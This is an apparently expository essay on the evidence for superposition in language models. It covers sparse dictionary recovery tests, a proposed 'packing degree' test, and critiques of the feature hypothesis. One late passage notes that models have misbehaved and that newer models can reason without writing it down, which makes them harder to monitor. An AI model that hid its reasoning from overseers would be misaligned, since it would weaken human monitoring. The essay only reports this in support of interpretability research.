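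A BatchTopK dictionary, which keeps the largest latent values across a batch rather than within each sample, explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. Two other recent designs did about as badly. An ordinary TopK dictionary recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's fixed limit for each sample leaves less room for alternative solutions. The TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries had the same number of latents, so a count would not have shown which one recovered the features.

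They then made some features much more common than others, as in real text. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, or about 1,380, and the others recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most common.

TopK's success on the first test is surprising, because TopK dictionaries agree less across seeds than ReLU dictionaries do on real activations. Low agreement on a language model may therefore mean that the model's activations contain structure other than separate directions, such as curves or shared planes, rather than that the method is bad at finding separate directions when they exist.

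The planted features are also likely to be harder to recover than those in a real layer. With 20 features active out of 3,200, k ln(M/k) is about 101, slightly more than the 100 dimensions available, so the test is close to the limit of what even a nonlinear decoder could recover. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions and 50 features active out of a million, k ln(M/k) is about 500, or an eighth of the dimensions.

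High reconstruction scores are also easy to achieve in so few dimensions. By the rough formula for noise, 20 well-chosen latents from 3,200 random directions could explain over 90% of the variance of any activation in 100 dimensions, so a score of 67% doesn't show that the latents are the right ones. But the dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 9B explains 69% of the variance, compared with 28% for noise, so its latents must fit the activations far better than random directions would. However, Korznikov and colleagues found that dictionaries with partly random directions score almost as well on common tests of interpretability.

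## Do the counts and the unexplained error support superposition?

Dictionary counts are far higher than the number of dimensions, but they are counts of latents, and superposition is a claim about features. To establish superposition in a trained layer, researchers would need to list more features than the layer has dimensions and show that a single decoder of a specified type can recover every one of them to a specified accuracy. Nobody seems to have published such a result for a language model.

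### The packing degree

Shi and colleagues propose a measure of this called the packing degree. For a given type of decoder and tolerance ε, they take the largest set of features in which each feature overlaps with at least one other and a single decoder of that type can read back every feature with an R² of at least 1 − ε. The packing degree is the size of that set divided by d. A value above 1 establishes superposition, because at most d directions can be at right angles to each other in d dimensions. At a required R² of 0.95, the invented four-dimensional layer from the first section has a packing degree of 1.5 for ReLU decoders and 0 for linear ones.

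A result has to name its decoder, since Garg and colleagues showed that linear representation doesn't imply linear accessibility. If R² is the standard and the features are uncorrelated, linear decoders can never get far above 1:

1. Rewrite the activation as d uncorrelated coordinates.
2. Uncorrelated features can't account for more than all of a coordinate's variance, so the squared correlations between one coordinate and all the features add up to at most 1.
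3. The best linear decoder's R² for a feature is the sum of that feature's squared correlations with the d coordinates.
4. The R² values of all the features therefore add up to at most d.

If each feature must have an R² of at least 0.8, at most d/0.8 features can meet that threshold, so the packing degree is at most 1.25. Two independent features in one dimension exactly reach the limit in step 4, each with an R² of 0.5.

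Linear readouts can still handle more than d features by Garg and colleagues' standard, absolute error. A feature that is active on one token in 1,000 has a variance of only 0.001, so a readout with a typical error of 0.15, or an error variance of 0.0225, has an R² of about −21. But a threshold at 0.6 would remove nearly all of that error, so a practical test needs a decoder with a threshold.

One study that Shi and colleagues review comes fairly close to such a test. In 2023 Gurnee and colleagues probed the Pythia models for more than a hundred properties of text. The summed activations of three neurons distinguished one compound word almost perfectly from other combinations of tokens, although each neuron also responded to unrelated phrases. Gurnee and colleagues interpreted this as superposition, but they didn't try to show that the model had more features than neurons. Shi and colleagues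 conclude that no one has yet tested whether the number of recoverable features exceeds a model's width.

### Why a wide dictionary doesn't pass

A dictionary's encoder computes each latent's value from the activation, so every latent can be read from the activation perfectly. If latents counted as features, anyone could produce any packing degree. For example, applying a ReLU to the activation's projection onto each of 23,040 random directions in a layer with 2,304 dimensions would give 23,040 perfectly readable "features", ten per dimension, even if the activations were pure noise. The list of features therefore has to come from outside the activations, for example from properties of the text.

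Even then, it is easy to get a high number without learning much:

- Llama 2 7B has 32,000 token embeddings in 4,096 dimensions. A decoder that picks the closest embedding identifies the token exactly, as long as no two embeddings coincide, so the packing degree is 7.8. But only one token is present at a time, so the features never interfere.
- If a model arranges the seven days of the week on a circle, a threshold on the measurement along each day's direction identifies the day exactly. That is seven features in two dimensions, or 3.5 per dimension, though one could equally call it a single two-dimensional feature.
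- Suppose a layer stores ten colours and ten shapes at right angles in 20 dimensions. A decoder can detect "blue square" by adding the measurements for "blue" and "square", subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU. It can do the same for all 100 combinations, which gives 120 readable properties in 20 dimensions without any superposition.

### A test on an open model

A fair test would use concepts that can occur together and check that the model already represents them, to make sure the decoder isn't computing them itself. Such a test seems feasible with current tools.

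| Choice | Value |
|---|---|
| Layer | Residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, d = 2,304 |
| Concepts | 5,000, each active on about one token in 1,000 |
| Labels | 30 million tokens, labelled by another model that sees only the text |
| Data split | 20 million tokens for fitting the decoder, 10 million for testing it |
| Decoder | One linear map, then one threshold per concept, with output 0 or 1 |
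| Accuracy | R² of at least 0.8 on the test tokens |
| Evidence of superposition | More than 2,304 concepts pass, after the controls |

Each concept would be active on about 10,000 test tokens, and an R² of 0.8 allows about 2,000 misses and false alarms combined. If 3,000 concepts passed, the packing degree would be at least 1.3.

A smaller model would need fewer labels but would be a less fair test. Suppose 50 features of equal strength are active, with random directions. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.26, and the best threshold gives an R² of about 0.5 for a concept that is active on one token in 1,000. In Gemma 2 2B, the standard deviation is 0.15, and R² can reach 0.99. A failure in GPT-2 small could therefore mean only that a one-step decoder is too weak for a layer of that size.

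The controls would matter more than the exact numbers.

1. **The current token.** Score each concept only on tokens that don't give it away, such as "the" in a passage about tennis. A decoder that sees only the token's identity should fail.
2. **An untrained network.** Repeat the test on the same architecture with random weights. Shi and colleagues point out that random networks already make many properties of their input linearly readable, so concepts that pass there shouldn't count.
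3. **Exclusive concepts.** If only one member of a group can be active at a time, as with days of the week, count the dimensions that the group occupies instead of its members.
4. **Combinations.** Look for small sets of other concepts whose labels predict this one, such as "tennis" and "in French" for "tennis in French". Remove the directions of those parts from the activations and refit the decoder. If it can no longer read the combination, drop the combination from the count. (Removing all 4,999 other concepts would be no use, because their directions probably fill the whole space.)

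The decoder also has to stay simple. A large nonlinear probe might compute a concept that the model itself never does.

Passing would show that the concepts are accessible, but not that the model uses them. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* tested use with directions built from labels, each calculated by subtracting the overall average activation from the average for one name. As Shi and colleagues describe it, rebuilding activations from these directions preserved the model's behaviour on the task, and removing the directions destroyed it. Editing them had much the same effect as substituting the activation from a different sentence. Researchers could run similar checks on a sample of the concepts that pass.

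If fewer than 2,304 concepts passed, superposition could still be true, because people would have chosen the concepts to test and the model may represent different ones.

### How much the existing counts help

Without such a test, the best argument from the counts is how far they exceed the number of dimensions. Google's widest dictionary for Gemma 2 9B has 1,048,576 latents for a layer of 3,584 dimensions. If just one latent in 290 stood for a separate, recoverable feature, the layer would have more features than dimensions and would therefore be in superposition. This would be true even if all the other latents were duplicates or split features.

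A dictionary could have a million latents even if the model had only 3,584 features, all at right angles. Those features form 6.4 million possible pairs, so pairs alone could fill the dictionary, and training rewards latents for common combinations. Leask and colleagues' results count somewhat against this possibility. When they decomposed GPT-2 latents into units, even three units per dimension left much of the latents' directions unexplained.

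The margin makes superposition likely, in other words, but it can't replace a test with independently defined features.

### What the unexplained error would mean

The error that dictionaries leave could support either side, depending on what it contains.

If the unexplained error consists largely of rare features that no dictionary has a latent for yet, then M is larger than any count so far, possibly by orders of magnitude, and superposition is more extreme than the dictionaries suggest. A billion features in Gemma 2 9B's layer would be about 280,000 per dimension. The clinical dictionaries captured structure missing from Google's general ones, which is evidence that at least some of the error comes from such rare features.

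But a very rare feature only counts if something can read it back, which gets harder with rarity because false alarms have to be rarer than the feature itself. With 60 equally strong features active in random directions in 3,584 dimensions, the best threshold reads a feature that is active on one token in 1,000 with an R² of about 0.997. For a feature active on one token in 10 billion, the best R² is about 0.77, which would fail the test above. A model might do better with well-chosen directions or several steps of decoding, but the calculation suggests that the number of recoverable features could be well below the number of things in the model's training data.

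If the error is mostly dense, which would fit the roughly constant nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues found in some middle layers, then describing activations as sums of a few sparse features is incomplete. Superposition could still hold for the features that dictionaries have found, because a dense component would disturb them only slightly. If all of the nonlinear error at a million latents were dense and spread evenly over the layer, it would have about a fifth of the variance of the explained part, so with 60 features active it would interfere with a readout about as much as 12 extra active features. That would raise the standard deviation of the total interference by less than 10%.

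A curved residual would instead mean that some of the layer's features need two or more dimensions each, so the number of features per dimension would depend on how one counts them. These features could still share dimensions with others, so a curved residual wouldn't refute superposition either. The interpretation of known cases is also contested. Models do seem to use the circle for days of the week, but Shi and colleagues note that a circle could also arise when a layer compresses several correlated one-dimensional features.

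### Interference doesn't predict the constant

The constant in the error curves could be read as the error from packing too many features into too few dimensions. That error has a lower bound. For M directions of length 1 in d dimensions, the squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs of distinct directions, total at least M(M − d)/d. If a decoder measures each feature along its own direction, and the features are uncorrelated with equal variance, the average squared error per feature is at least M/d − 1 times that variance. With ten features per dimension, it is at least nine times the variance.

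But this is error in the features' values, while the constant is error in the rebuilt activation. A decoder can get the features' values wrong and still rebuild the activation exactly. In the example with two features in one dimension, the ReLU decoder gets both values wrong when both features are active, but the activation rebuilt from its two estimates, ReLU(h) − ReLU(−h), always equals the stored number h.

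The same happens on a larger scale, with ten features per dimension, directions spread evenly over the space and no noise. The best linear readout still misses 90% of each feature's variance, yet multiplying its estimates by the feature directions and adding the results gives exactly the original activation.

The bound also doesn't involve the width of the dictionary, so it doesn't predict where the error levels off as the dictionary grows. A constant wouldn't be a sign of superposition either, because a layer with d features at right angles plus some Gaussian noise would also produce one. Interference might contribute to the constant indirectly, by causing the encoder to activate the wrong latents. When Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search, the total error fell, but the nonlinear part fell only slightly. Since that part seems to make up most of the constant, mistakes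 that such a search can correct probably explain little of it.

### The working hypothesis and its critics

Anthropic's interpretability team used superposition as a working hypothesis for its work on sparse dictionaries. The team had found that training can produce superposition in toy networks, but thought it very unclear what would carry over to real networks. If the hypothesis were correct, sparse dictionaries should find interpretable directions in language models, and they did.

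Lewis Smith, who worked on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, argued in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) that many people had drawn too strong a conclusion from this success. (He is not the Smith who worked with Engels and Tegmark.) He distinguished a weak claim, that models represent some things as directions, from a strong one, that they represent everything this way. He considered the weak claim well supported. However, finding many linear features doesn't show that models represent everything as directions.

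His main argument concerns knowledge that a system has without representing it anywhere in particular, an idea he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, may choose one move over another because the chosen move had a better average result in a deep search of possible continuations. The program "knows" that the move is better, but no single internal variable represents the reason. Similarly, a network could use a collection of circuits and heuristics to apply the rule for how knights move, without having a feature for the rule.

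Much of the case for billions of undiscovered features rests on facts that models can output but for which no dictionary has a latent, such as those about London's missing boroughs. If some of this knowledge is tacit, those facts don't each need a feature, and extrapolating from them overestimates M.

One reader objected that experiments might not be able to show whether the strong hypothesis is false or is true but involves features people can't understand. Smith replied that a structure with a clear function that doesn't fit the one-direction model would be evidence against the hypothesis, and gave the circular features as an example. He also thought that if the strong hypothesis were true, good dictionaries should converge on a set of true features, perhaps with a visible change in the scaling curves, but he knew of no evidence for this even in toy models. That seems too pessimistic about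 toy models, since the 2022 experiments on synthetic activations did find such a change.

In a later review of his own post, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and called the strong hypothesis wrong. None of this is an argument against superposition itself, which requires only the weak claim, because a layer could hold more than d linear features alongside much that isn't linear.

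Another problem is that superposition explains why feature directions must overlap, but not why particular ones do. In *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), Jake Mendel, then at Apollo Research, imagines giving someone a list of every feature in a layer and when it is active, then letting them choose nearly orthogonal directions at random. Even if the list were perfect, he argues, their copy would lack something the model can use. The directions for days of the week, for example, are similar and also lie on a circle in the right order. Maps of latent directions also show related latents grouped together, and splitting produces families of neighbouring latents.

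A researcher who worked on circular features replied that such shapes seemed uncommon. His group had examined about 2,000 clusters of latents from Mistral 7B, and only the days of the week and the months of the year seemed clearly interesting. He said their methods might have missed others. In a later review, Adam Scherlis agreed with Mendel that features sit near similar features, so the overlaps carry meaning and aren't just a side effect of crowding. But he disputed Mendel's suggestion that the description might be allowed to include correlations between features, because a full set of correlations would contain nearly all of the structure in question.

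A meaningful arrangement is compatible with a large M, although it undermines capacity estimates that assume random directions. Another of Mendel's suggestions casts more doubt on the counts. Suppose a layer places sentences so that distance reflects difference in meaning. A sentence about a blue boat would then be near other sentences about blue things and near others about boats. A sparse autoencoder would find latents for both groups because the groups exist in the text, even if the model computes with positions in the space and never uses "blue" or "boat" as separate units. Interpretable latents alone can't rule this out. The causal checks in the test above would help, because they show whether changing one concept's direction has the effect that a separate feature should have.

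The most recent challenge concerns neurons. Researchers originally proposed superposition to explain why many neurons respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this explanation was wrong for InceptionV1, the image model in which he and Chris Olah had found a well-known example. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3 32B, he gives a preliminary estimate that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative sides, taken separately) have one main job, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find that neurons in language models are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

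If Cammarata is right, confusing neurons are no longer good evidence for superposition. They were never conclusive, because rotating orthogonal features also makes neurons respond to several of them. But clean neurons don't show that the residual stream has enough dimensions to give each feature its own, and they may suggest the opposite. By the middle of a deep transformer, far more neurons have written to the stream than it has dimensions. If most of those neurons do distinct jobs and later layers can distinguish their outputs, the stream must hold far more features than dimensions. Whether later layers can do so is again the question of recoverability.

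### The change of priorities in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding networks by decomposing them into interpretable components (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Over the previous year, it had shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

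Some of the reasons are about urgency. Models have misbehaved in ways the team needs to investigate, and newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor from their output. Lindsey also reports that a complete account has proven difficult.

The announcement implies that Anthropic is now less likely to spend heavily on cataloguing every feature, and the record for dictionary width may stand for some time. But it is weak evidence for or against superposition, because a full account would be difficult whether a layer held billions of sparse features or much of the layer didn't consist of such features at all.

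Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), whose authors include Lewis Smith and Josh Engels. Other researchers still defend the older goal. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that the field is making good progress towards simpler and more faithful descriptions of circuits, and that full understanding would make it much easier to work out what a model is doing. The packing-degree test doesn't depend on who is right, since it needs only a few thousand labelled concepts in one layer.
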